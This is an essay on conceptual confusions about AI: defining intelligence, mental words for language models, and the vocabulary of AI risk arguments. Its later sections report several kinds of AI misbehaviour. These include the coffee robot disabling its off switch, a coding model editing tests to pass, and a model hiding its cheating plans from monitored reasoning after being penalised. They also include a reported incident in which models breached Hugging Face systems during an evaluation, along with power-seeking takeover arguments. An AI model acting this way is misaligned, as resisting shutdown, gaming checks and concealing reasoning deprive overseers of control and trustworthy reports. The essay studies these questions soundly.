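Shimi's reply makes a convincing case for defining intelligence before explaining how it works, just as assayers needed some way to recognise gold before chemists could discover what it was made of. Ngo's complaint is stronger when people use the definition to make predictions. For example, a company can't use Legg and Hutter's formula to work out whether more data or a different network would raise its model's score.

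In the 2022 interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo told Filan that general intelligence is a "pre-paradigmatic concept", meaning that we know roughly what it looks like but not how it works. People were in a similar position with energy at the start of the industrial revolution, and he hopes that a precise concept of intelligence will emerge as one did for energy. He also described three ways to think about generality: coping with a wide range of environments, learning new tasks from a few examples, and acting coherently over long periods. The first resembles Legg and Hutter's definition, and the second Chollet's.

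Ngo thinks the three go together because a system can handle a narrow task by memorising rules of thumb, but can't memorise enough to cover many environments, long projects or tasks with little data. This explanation begins to define intelligence by process. It could be false, for example if systems that learn quickly turned out to be no better at long projects. To check it, researchers would need a way to measure each of the three outcomes.

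### One intelligence or many?

Ngo also thinks that, as a first approximation, a system can have more or less intelligence. He mentioned a parody paper arguing that no machine could be bigger than a human, because size might mean height, weight or width. The parody works because we readily call a lorry bigger than a person, but a lorry is bigger in all three ways. Someone tall and thin is not clearly bigger than someone short and heavy, and GPT-5's memory score makes comparing it with an educated adult look more like comparing those two people.

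Psychologists have argued over a similar question about people. In the early twentieth century Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Louis Thurstone distinguished seven primary abilities instead, and Howard Gardner later proposed several separate "intelligences", including musical and interpersonal ones. Many psychologists now put *g* at the top of a hierarchy with more specialised abilities below it. The correlations are real, but they don't show that a single mechanism produces them.

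*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that AI researchers have a version of this disagreement, usually without stating it. *Realists* believe that intelligence is one universal process that science can discover, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. *Pluralists* believe that there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular body and environment, and that ranking them makes no sense. People can also mix the two views, for example by believing in a universal process but testing one ability at a time because nobody has a good universal test.

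Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distances and directions they have walked. A realist would say that ants and people both solve the problem of planning a route, in different ways. A pluralist would say that the "problem" is the observer's invention, and that the ant's method would fail badly in a forest. Both agree about what the ant does, so part of their dispute is about whether to use one word for what ants and people do. The rest is about whether studying ants will teach us anything about human navigation, which researchers can find out.

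According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realist and pluralist conceptions of intelligence lead to different choices at each stage of research. Realists tend to build one large model for everything and combine results from many fields into a single score. Pluralists tend to build specialised models and use separate tests, such as one for tracking what other people believe, without combining the results. When a model fails at long-term planning, realists usually expect more training or the addition of a missing component to fix it, while pluralists suspect that the model works in a fundamentally different way from people. Realists worry most about superintelligence and favour rules based on what a system can do, while pluralists worry more about present harms in particular fields and favour rules based on how people use the system.

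These are tendencies, and some of the connections are loose. Oldenburg and colleagues count Legg and Hutter as realists, but *Universal Intelligence* treats intelligence as an effect that many different capacities could produce, so its formula doesn't require a single process. A pluralist can also worry about catastrophe, since a system would need only a few dangerous abilities to cause one. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if pluralists count every strategy that suits its environment as intelligent, then nearly every living species is intelligent and the word explains nothing. They suggest that pluralists might instead compare systems by how dangerous, efficient or innovative they are, which in effect replaces the word with more specific questions.

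They also claim that realists and pluralists draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Their main example contrasts a 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues with Melanie Mitchell's 2021 essay "Why AI is Harder Than We Think". Bubeck and his colleagues thought GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete AGI. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. But Mitchell wrote two years before GPT-4 came out, so she and Bubeck were not looking at the same evidence.

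The dispute over "emergent" abilities is a better example, because both sides look at the same models. Some skills seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Realists may see a leap in reasoning, while critics say the jump comes from marking answers only as right or wrong. Suppose a model must get all five digits of a sum right, and its chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others. If that chance rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of correct answers rises from 3 to 59 per cent. Researchers can check this explanation by marking each digit separately, so this part of the dispute doesn't depend on anyone's philosophy of intelligence. They can also test whether training a model on mathematics makes it better at law or at finding its way round a building. If improvements regularly carry over to tasks very different from the training, that supports the realists' view.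 If they don't, a single intelligence score will leave out most of what we want to know about a model.

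## Do words such as "thinks" and "knows" mislead people about AI?

People expect to argue about the word "intelligence", but they say with little thought that software "reads", "knows" or "remembers" something. Critics have complained since the 1970s that such words credit programs with abilities they lack. Some people make the opposite complaint, that phrases like "it just predicts the next word" make people overlook abilities a system does have.

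### Wishful mnemonics

Programmers give the parts of a program *mnemonics*, names that remind them what each part is for. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers chose names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics" because they described what the researchers hoped the code would do. Someone who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes that it understands, which still has to be shown, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it did part of what understanding involves.

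This is much like Chalmers's elimination test, applied to a program. McDermott claimed only that the loop's name was no evidence that it could understand anything, not that it couldn't.

The names of training methods and tests can mislead people about AI, even though no programmer writes a part called UNDERSTAND into an LLM. Training sets an LLM's billions of numbers, and none of them has a name. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gives "machine learning" as an example. Someone who has learned something can usually apply it in a new setting, but machines often couldn't, and a subfield called "transfer learning" worked on the problem. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has a similar complaint about "reward", and others object to "scheming". Programs also beat the human scores on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension", sometimes by exploiting statistical shortcuts,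 and one headline read "Computers are getting better than humans at reading".

Mitchell also used the example of reading in a talk summarised in the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021). We call it "reading" when a program extracts information from a text, and then easily come to believe that the program does much the same as a human reader. Mitchell regards analogies as central to intelligence, but she worries that people accept this one without checking it.

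One defence of these words is that they are shorthand. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, said that only towards the end of one match "AlphaGo thought it would win". This is easy to translate, because the program estimated its chance of winning. IBM's claim that its Watson system "understands context and nuance in seven languages" is much harder to translate into anything a customer could check. Mitchell replies that even innocent shorthand can mislead the public and influence how experts think without their noticing. That seems right, but shorthand does less harm when the speaker can say what it stands for.

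Researchers can also check a name after they have given it. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2023 project in which GPT-4 wrote labels for the artificial neurons of GPT-2, an older model. A label might be that a neuron responds to military words. The researchers then measured how well each label matched the neuron's behaviour. The correlation was at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 neurons, but for the vast majority the labels, though plausible, did not capture what the neuron did.

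Wishful mnemonics are one of four fallacies that Mitchell blames for overconfident predictions about AI. The others are:

- treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence;
- assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and that what is hard for people is hard for machines;
- assuming that intelligence is all in the brain and could exist without a body.

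Changing the vocabulary would not prevent these three fallacies, since someone who never says "thinks" can still commit all of them. In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest things for machines, and chatbots now do it fluently. Her general warning, that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether machines will be able to do it, doesn't depend on that example. The last "fallacy" may not be one, because cognitive scientists still disagree about whether a mind needs a body.

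### When a model "reasons"

Developers train some LLMs to write intermediate text before answering, and call this text "reasoning" or "thinking". Asked for 47 × 36, such a model might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then give the total, 1,692. Saying that the model "reasoned" could mean any of several things.

Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that writing out the steps improves a model's performance on tasks involving logic. This is unsurprising, since everything a model has written so far is part of the input for its next token.

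Another claim is that the text describes how the network reached its answer. This doesn't follow from the first claim, because a network might have memorised the answer and written plausible steps anyway. Researchers can test whether the answer depends on the written steps by altering one and seeing whether the answer changes. A network can also take intermediate steps without writing them down. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and traced its internal activity. They found that it first arrived at Texas and went from there to Austin.

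The most ambitious claim is that the system has a general method, which would also work on harder problems of the same kind. In 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models increasingly large versions of logic puzzles, and the models failed on the large ones. Keller and Eisenmann report the conclusion that such models do not think, but object that this treats thinking as all or nothing, although people too have cognitive abilities to different degrees.

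The failures are hard to interpret. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n discs between pegs and the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A system that uses the right method but makes an average of one mistake per 1,000 moves will solve the puzzle 97 per cent of the time with five discs (31 moves), 36 per cent with ten (1,023 moves) and 2 per cent with twelve (4,095 moves). A system with no general method would also do worse as the puzzle grew, so researchers have to look at where the errors occur to tell the two apart. In either case, a user who heard that the model "reasons" and expected it to solve the twelve-disc puzzle would be misled.

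### "It just predicts the next word"

People who reject mental words for LLMs often rely on an argument like this:

1. An LLM does nothing but predict the next token, and its developers trained it to do exactly that.
2. This explains everything the LLM writes.
3. If we can explain some behaviour without mentioning mental states, that behaviour is no evidence of mental states.
4. The only evidence that an LLM has mental states is what it writes.
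5. So there is no evidence that an LLM has mental states.

The conclusion is only that we have no reason to believe an LLM has mental states, which is weaker than people usually suppose. To show that an LLM cannot have them, one must argue separately that mental states require something LLMs lack, such as a body or a history of sharing thoughts with others.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine both arguments in *Deflating Deflationism*. They use *deflationism* for the view that it is always a mistake to attribute mental states to LLMs, and *inflationism* for the view that it is sometimes right. They begin with a presumption in favour of minds, taken from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. If you had written letters to a pen friend all your life, you would conclude that your friend had a mind even if you had never seen them, and it would be arbitrary to change your view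 merely because the friend turned out to be a machine. But a deflationist can also point out that the machine learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, which might explain the letters without a mind, so the numbered argument deserves an answer.

The first premise is no longer accurate for most products, because developers later train the models in other ways. Keller and Eisenmann add that a simple training objective need not produce simple processing. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, but it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. This analogy shows only that complex processing is possible. The intermediate step from Dallas to Texas is better evidence, because researchers found it in an actual model.

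Grzankowski and colleagues challenge the second premise further. "Predicting the next token" describes what a model produces but not how. A network could predict what follows "2 + 2 =" by doing arithmetic, and complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by drawing a logical inference, or it might have memorised either answer. The next-token description would fit anything the model wrote, so we can't use it to predict which tests the model will pass. The claim that the model can keep track of what other people believe could turn out to be false, but it is more informative because it implies that the model will pass further tests of that ability.

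The third premise holds only when the two explanations compete. A neuroscientist can explain in terms of nerve cells why someone reached for a glass of water, but that doesn't mean the person wasn't thirsty. A deflationist who thinks that "it's just matrix multiplication" rules out mental states has to explain why "it's just nerve cells" doesn't. There may be a good answer, but the argument doesn't include one.

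The second argument is no stronger than the first. In the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and co-authors wrote that an LLM's text is not grounded in any intention to communicate or any model of the reader's mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model could learn to represent what readers want, especially when developers train it on human ratings. Whether a model does so is an empirical question that can't be settled by looking at its training history. The version of the argument that appeals to the lack of a body relies on a theory of the mind that many cognitive scientists reject.

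### What test failures show

Another argument against attributing mental states to LLMs points to their mistakes. If a model had some ability, it would succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so a failure should lower our confidence that it has the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of inference but warn that a failure can have other causes. For example, LLMs were notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters, so the problem is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

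Other errors look like hasty associations. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of his injured son, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer in a version where the mother had died in the crash. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two", although Noah built the Ark, and we don't conclude from this that they can't reason.

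This comparison shows that a single odd error is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability. Many errors that people don't make are stronger evidence, but how many it takes depends on what we count as part of the ability. A dispute that seems to be about test results can therefore depend on a definition. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against something they believe. If that discomfort is part of what belief is, an LLM that feels nothing has no beliefs, however well it performs. If it is just something that tends to accompany belief in humans, its absence doesn't show that an LLM lacks beliefs.

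### What survives of deflationism

The deflationary argument still works against reports of conscious experience. Human writing is full of descriptions of pain and joy, and a network trained on it would produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Training explains the reports so well that we don't need to suppose any experience behind them. An LLM's statement that it is sad is therefore very weak evidence that it is, though this doesn't prove that it isn't.

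Grzankowski and colleagues defend a "modest inflationism" about knowledge, belief and desire. They borrow the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, on which a creature believes something if it has an internal state that represents that thing and plays the usual causal role of a belief. They call this "F-belief" and allow that human belief may involve more. In their view, an LLM that met these conditions would have a real but lean kind of mental state.

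Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that shows how one might look for such states. The researchers fed true and false statements to Llama-3-8B, a small LLM, and recorded its internal activity. They then trained a probe, like those used on Othello-GPT, to tell from this activity whether a statement was true. The probe correctly classified 94 per cent of new, unambiguous statements. So an LLM can write something false even when its network contains information about what is true. In such a case, "the model knew that this was false" can be a reasonable description. To establish an F-belief, though, researchers would also have to show that the model uses the information the way people use their beliefs.

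Grzankowski and colleagues also note that many people attribute beliefs to LLMs, and they treat this as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, about what "belief" means. This is less convincing, because people do so partly as a result of product design. As Lin points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), interfaces and training encourage chatbots to write in a friendly first person. If companies had trained chatbots to write like a railway timetable, people would probably talk about them differently, even if the models contained the same information.

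### Does the wording change what people believe?

Whether mental words mislead anyone is something researchers can test. In experiments that predate ChatGPT, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, varied what they called a decision-making system. In the first, each of 397 people, mostly in Britain, saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", with no further description. They then rated whatever the term referred to on six properties. The term explained this much of the variation in their ratings:

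| Property | Variation explained by the term |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% |
| Tangibility | 36% |
| Competence | 18% |
| Controllability | 14% |
| Human-likeness | 14% |
| Complexity | 11% |

People considered "artificial intelligence" more human-like than most of the other terms. These effects are large, but they don't show that anyone was misled. A computer really is more familiar and tangible than machine learning, and people who saw different terms may have pictured different machines.

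The same people also judged how well the system would do 13 tasks compared with a human. The term used for the system made no significant difference to their ratings. The largest gap between "artificial intelligence" and any other term was 0.14 points on a five-point scale, about the same as its standard error. The task mattered far more, as people rated systems 1.7 points lower for diagnosing mental illness than for identifying faces.

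The second experiment is a better test because it kept the situation fixed and changed only the name. Its 622 participants read that either a human manager or a system, called by one of six names, had assigned an employee a maintenance job or evaluated his calls with customers. They then rated fairness and trust on seven-point scales. They considered the decision fairer when the story said "algorithm" or "sophisticated statistical model" than when it said "artificial intelligence". They also trusted a system with either of those names, or "robot", more than one called "artificial intelligence". The wording had no significant effect on answers to a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just.

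The label "artificial intelligence" made people somewhat less trusting, the opposite of what critics of hype fear. No term got the best ratings for every task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for evaluating Chris and the worst for assigning him work.

Langer and colleagues warn that the choice of term can affect whether a study replicates. They repeated an experiment in which Min Kyung Lee had found no significant difference between people's trust in an algorithm and in a human manager when the task was to assign work. They got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four terms people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. One of those four was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so terminology can't be the whole reason the results differed.

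Inie, Druga, Zukerman and Bender (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, randomly assigning each person to a version with or without human-like wording. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with human-like descriptions. Trust seemed to depend more on the combination of the type of product and the type of human-like wording. A simple comparison of two groups of 477 would usually detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so a large overall effect is unlikely. The null result is also somewhat more credible because Bender is a prominent critic of human-like language about AI.

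Other work that Lin reviews suggests that human-likeness matters in some settings. In user studies, human-like cues in an interface changed people's judgements of accuracy and risk. Nationally representative surveys link the metaphors people use for AI to how much they trust it and whether they adopt it. Surveys can't easily show which comes first, though, because people who already trust a chatbot may be more likely to call it a friend. A chatbot that talks like a person may also affect its users more than a product description that uses the word "thinks".

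Even a clear effect on trust would not show that the words mislead people. People trust a system too much only if it is less reliable than they think, and the systems in the Langer and Inie experiments did not exist, so they had no actual reliability to compare with people's trust. Researchers could test the question more directly by telling some people that a real model "knows" chemistry and others that it "scores well on chemistry exams", asking both groups to predict its answers to new questions, and comparing how many mistakes each group makes.

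### Banning the words or giving them a job

One remedy is to remove mental words. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics* recommended removing language that describes AI as human-like from papers. The phrase "probabilistic automation", from the title of a paper by Inie and colleagues, could replace "AI".

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) offers a philosophical reason for withholding such words. Fenoglio draws on Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment that others can challenge and demand reasons for. When a person talks to an LLM, only the person takes part in this practice. People decide whether an output is correct and answer for the consequences, and the output counts for something only if people take it up. Fenoglio concludes that saying an LLM has goals or hallucinates is a category mistake, like asking what colour a number is.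 On this view, a more capable model would change nothing, because it would still lack a position among people who hold one another to account.

At least one tribunal's reasoning about accountability fits the argument. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, the tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, without needing a theory of the chatbot's mind.

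But something can have mental states without being accountable. Most people would say that a dog expects its dinner, though nobody holds a dog to commitments. Fenoglio could follow Brandom and deny that dogs have beliefs in the full sense, but that would show how demanding this sense of "belief" is.

The same gap appears in Fenoglio's discussion of an incident in July 2026. During an evaluation, OpenAI's models chained unforeseen exploits to do well on a narrow test, and breached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fenoglio denies that the models adopted a goal of their own, because people had set the objective, and calls the episode "unsupervised execution". That description sensibly keeps people responsible. But a security engineer trying to stop such a system has good reason to take Dennett's intentional stance and say that it "is trying to get a high score",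 whoever set the objective. Fenoglio and the engineer can agree about everything the models did while using "goal" for different purposes.

A blanket ban can also hide differences between machines. For Fenoglio, a hallucination arises when a reader expects truth from a system that only produces likely text, not from a failure inside the machine. But Bürger's probe suggests that some false statements come from networks with internal information about the truth, while others presumably come from networks without it. A developer would have to fix these two faults in different ways, and needs words to tell them apart.

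Lin prefers to keep the words and restrict them. Terms like "belief" and "intention" should stand only for functional roles that the writer has specified, and "understanding" should mean the ability to use information appropriately, separately from any conscious experience. Lin applies this approach to six common misconceptions, some of which credit LLMs with too much and others with too little:

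| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are just autocomplete | They learn by predicting tokens | Further training and tools change what the whole system can do |
| LLMs give the average of the internet | They learn the common patterns in text | Prompts and settings can draw very different outputs from one model |
| LLMs only copy their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages | Most outputs recombine patterns from many sources |
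| LLMs remember everything about me, or nothing | Their weights stay fixed during a chat | The product may store chats elsewhere and put them back into the prompt |
| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do add separate filters | The training changes the same weights that hold the model's skills |
| LLMs think like people, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without human-like minds | Doing a task well doesn't require beliefs, aims or feelings |

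The method works best in the row about memory. It replaces "Does the chatbot remember me?" with questions an engineer can answer: whether the information is in the weights, in the current prompt or in a separate database, and who can read it there. The last row is less neutral than it looks, because Lin simply states that LLMs have no unified beliefs and no consciousness. Inflationists and deflationists disagree partly about this, so the table can't settle their dispute.

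One of Lin's medical examples shows how a fair word can still mislead. In a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors using conventional resources, but doctors who could consult it scored only 2 points higher than doctors who could not, which was not a significant difference. Someone told that GPT-4 "knew" more about the cases would naturally have expected it to help doctors much more than that. Replacing "knew" with "scored higher" would not have prevented the bad inference, because people also needed to know how the doctors would use the system. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85 per cent, against 75 per cent with conventional resources.

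Refusing to apply a word such as "thinking" to AI can also mislead. The publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science tell authors that LLMs are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin would prefer them to name the tasks and state how reliably the system performs each. That would better help an author decide whether to trust an AI's summary of a paper, though better wording may not change behaviour much. In one analysis, about 70 per cent of journals had AI policies, but there was no detectable difference in AI-assisted writing between journals with and without them.

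Giving mental words a restricted meaning works best when writer and reader share the definition. Two engineers can safely use "the model knows p" as shorthand if they have agreed it means that the model's internal activity carries the information and affects its answers. But the definition may be lost when others report the work. Lin cites evidence that human-like language has become more common in computer science papers and that news coverage amplifies it. A journalist who reads about an F-belief is likely to write "belief". In a press release or on a product page, it is therefore safer to describe what the system did, how often it succeeded and on which tasks, even if the researchers still say "knows" among themselves.

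## Which conceptual confusions matter most in arguments about AI risk?

A confusion matters in an argument about risk if removing it would change a prediction or a decision. We can test this by writing out the argument as people make it, replacing the confused word with a separate term for each of its meanings, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the next step is to find out who was relying on that conclusion.

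Suppose a company will delay a product if it thinks the chance of a serious accident is above 10 per cent. If clearing up a confusion lowers its estimate from 40 to 30 per cent, the company will still delay, but if the estimate falls from 12 to 8 per cent, it will go ahead. The larger correction could still change the decision of another company with a threshold of 35 per cent.

Chalmers's elimination test detects verbal disputes but doesn't measure how much they matter, and even a purely verbal dispute can matter if it leads a government to fund the wrong research. The ranking test relies partly on judgement, because a confusion does more damage the more people commit it, and there is little data on how many do.

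The confusions that matter most are probably those in which people mistake facts about a system's training or behaviour for facts about what it wants, because developers choose safeguards based on what they think it wants. Confusing intelligence with goals can lead to bigger errors, but specialists have been warned about that for years.

### Intelligence, goals and consciousness

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He called this the *orthogonality thesis*, after the perpendicular axes of a graph. By "intelligence" he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, which he treated as a single quantity. The thesis blocks this argument:

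1. A superintelligent AI would be far wiser than we are.
2. Wise beings don't devote themselves to pointless or cruel goals.
3. So a superintelligent AI wouldn't either.

If "wiser" means "better at planning", the second step has no support, since people can be good at planning cruel acts. If it means "morally better", the first step assumes what the argument was supposed to show. Without this argument, a developer has to check a system's goals separately from its abilities.

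Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the opposite inference, that an intelligent system will want power. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in 2019 that intelligence no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. They argued that people have that drive because they evolved as social animals, and machines did not evolve. LeCun is far less worried than Bostrom, but both deny that intelligence brings any particular goal with it.

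Stuart Russell disagrees with LeCun and Zador about whether power would be useful to a machine that has no wish for it. He replied to them with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for the coffee, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected reward is 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. A robot that maximizes expected reward will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. But if disabling the switch reduces its reward by 0.1, its expected reward from doing so is only 0.9, and it will leave the switch alone.

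LeCun thought competent engineers would add penalties like this whenever they saw bad behaviour, but Russell doubted they would see it in time. This is a substantive disagreement about engineering rather than about the meaning of "intelligence".

Another confusion is the assumption that an AI must be conscious to be dangerous. John Searle, known for the Chinese room argument, reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that computers could not set out to destroy us on their own because they have no beliefs, desires or motivations, which he thought require a conscious mind. But a chess program can take your queen without wanting anything in that sense. If we replace "wants" with "selects actions by their predicted results", we can see that a system will select the same actions whether or not it feels anything. Consciousness may matter a great deal to how people should treat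 an AI, but its absence is no reason to skip precautions.

Some moral philosophers would dispute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They hold that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without being moved by it, so a good enough reasoner would also behave well. Bostrom can allow for this, because moral insight isn't part of what he means by intelligence. A more practical reply is that the thesis only covers what is possible in principle. An LLM gets its skills and its behavior from much the same text and ratings, so competence and good behavior may go together in the systems people build.

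The orthogonality thesis therefore removes one reason for confidence without showing that harm is likely. A typical argument for danger, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) summarise in *What Is AI Safety?*, adds that AI systems will become more agentic as they become more capable, meaning that they will pursue longer-term goals without supervision. It also adds that these goals will then probably conflict with human flourishing. Each of these steps is a separate prediction that needs its own evidence.

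### Changing the meaning of "agent" halfway through

Joseph Carlsmith set out such an argument unusually carefully in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them. He then gave a probability to each of six claims, assuming in each case that the earlier ones were true:

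| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People will have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
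| That would be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

He also warned that muddy abstractions about agency were among the likeliest ways for an argument like his to mislead. One way this could happen is that the word changes its meaning between premises. Let a *weak* agent be a system that plans and uses tools until a task ends, and a *strong* agent one that keeps pursuing its own long-term aims from task to task. Here are some invented probabilities:

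| | Developers build it | It seeks power, if built | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 0.95 | 0.05 | about 0.05 |
| Strong agent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Someone who has weak agents in mind for the first column and strong ones for the second will get 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, nearly twice the highest figure either meaning supports. Someone who does the reverse will get 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, which is too low on both meanings. This confusion is serious by the ranking test, and it can mislead sceptics as easily as people who are worried.

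Carlsmith's defenders can say that a forecaster needs a stable concept more than an exact one. In his 2023 report on scheming, Carlsmith requires only that we can predict an AI's behaviour well by treating it as though it pursued goals, which is Dennett's intentional stance. That seems good enough if the forecaster also says over what period and in which situations the prediction holds. We can predict a coding agent very well for an afternoon by assuming it wants its tests to pass, but we learn little from this about what it would do if it ran a company for a year.

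### Is reward what a trained system wants?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" attacks an inference about reinforcement learning, the kind of training that strengthens whatever earned a reward:

1. Developers train a system to maximise reward.
2. So the system wants reward.
3. So a clever enough system will seize control of whatever hands out the reward.

Turner thinks the second step confuses the training procedure with the thing it produces. In a simple version of the procedure, the network acts, a separate program calculates the reward R, and that program then changes the network's weights:

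new weights = old weights + α × R × (the direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

Here α is a small number that sets the size of the steps. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and it tidies a room with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and otherwise does nothing. w starts at 0, so the probability is 0.5, and the formula for the direction gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. To keep the sums easy, let α be 1. If the network tidies and the reward is 1, w rises to 0.5 and the probability of tidying rises to 0.62. With a reward of 2, the probability would rise to 0.73.

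So R determines how much the network changes, but the network in this example never receives R as an input. If the room also contained a button worth 1,000 points and the network never pressed it during training, 1,000 would never enter the calculation. Training could still produce a network that looks for such buttons, but the fact that developers used rewards doesn't imply that it will.

The inference does hold for some theoretical agents. Hutter's AIXI, for example, predicts the reward that would follow each course of action and picks the best. People can easily assume, without noticing, that trained networks work the same way. In a 2024 post on "the danger of suggestive names", Turner blamed part of the problem on the vocabulary, since "reward" sounds like something its recipient enjoys. McDermott's complaint about wishful mnemonics also applies here, except that the name encourages fear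 rather than hope.

The best reply is that training may well produce systems that pursue reward, even though the definition doesn't guarantee it. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that human graders make mistakes, and that a model which works out what graders will approve of can exploit those mistakes. It will get more reward than a model that does what the graders intended, so training will favour it. Turner is more doubtful that this usually happens, but he and Cotra are now disagreeing about what training produces, which researchers can study.

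Distinguishing a model that pursues reward from one whose habits were strengthened by reward changes what a developer should look for. Suppose training has rewarded a coding model for passing tests, and it has sometimes passed by editing them. If the model pursues reward, it should stop editing tests once it is sure that nobody is scoring it, and the developer's main task is to protect the scoring system. If training has only strengthened a habit, the model may keep editing tests in a customer's project, where no reward is available, and the developer needs to find out which behaviour training rewarded.

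### "Alignment" and "AI safety"

People can also agree about what a system wants and still disagree about what would count as aligning it. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, ask what researchers are trying to align and what they are trying to align it with. They describe three common answers:

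| Ideal | What researchers align | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour they can measure directly | The developer's intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people use them in society | An outside moral or social standard |
| Takeover avoidance | Whatever a very capable future system optimises for | Aims that don't include taking control |

The faulty inference is that because a method improves alignment, and alignment prevents a takeover, the method helps to prevent a takeover. Research that makes models state fewer falsehoods helps people who worry about misinformation. But someone who worries about a takeover may object to it, because a more accurate model is also more competent, and a model that better understands its own situation could hide its aims more effectively. Conversely, a recommendation system that maximises clicks does what its developer intended,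 but may make its users addicted or divide them politically.

The best evidence for a conflict comes from experiments on the intermediate text that reasoning models write. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when this text revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down its plans. This made its text look better but less useful for detecting cheating.

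Jha and colleagues also point out that asking for good behaviour and ruling out bad behaviour are logically the same, since a system that does only what we want does nothing we don't want. But they are not equally easy to test. It is fairly easy to test whether a model has improved at mathematics, but nobody can list all the ways it might go wrong. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, for example, made up more facts than GPT-4.5 on a test of questions about people.

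Jha and colleagues acknowledge that filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models can serve several of the three aims at once, but an outside evaluator still has to know which aims to test for. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without separating these aims, so an official worried about racial bias could end up ordering a test of whether a model can copy itself to other computers.

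Jha and colleagues go too far in claiming that if a measure serves one ideal and harms another, no single ideal can include both. A drug can help the heart and damage the liver, and doctors still weigh both effects under one concept of health. Jha and colleagues also don't know how large most of the conflicts are. They propose finding out how often methods that reduce false statements also improve the abilities a model would need to deceive people. For now, the ambiguity clearly affects which tests people order, but its effect on the risk of a takeover is mostly a guess.

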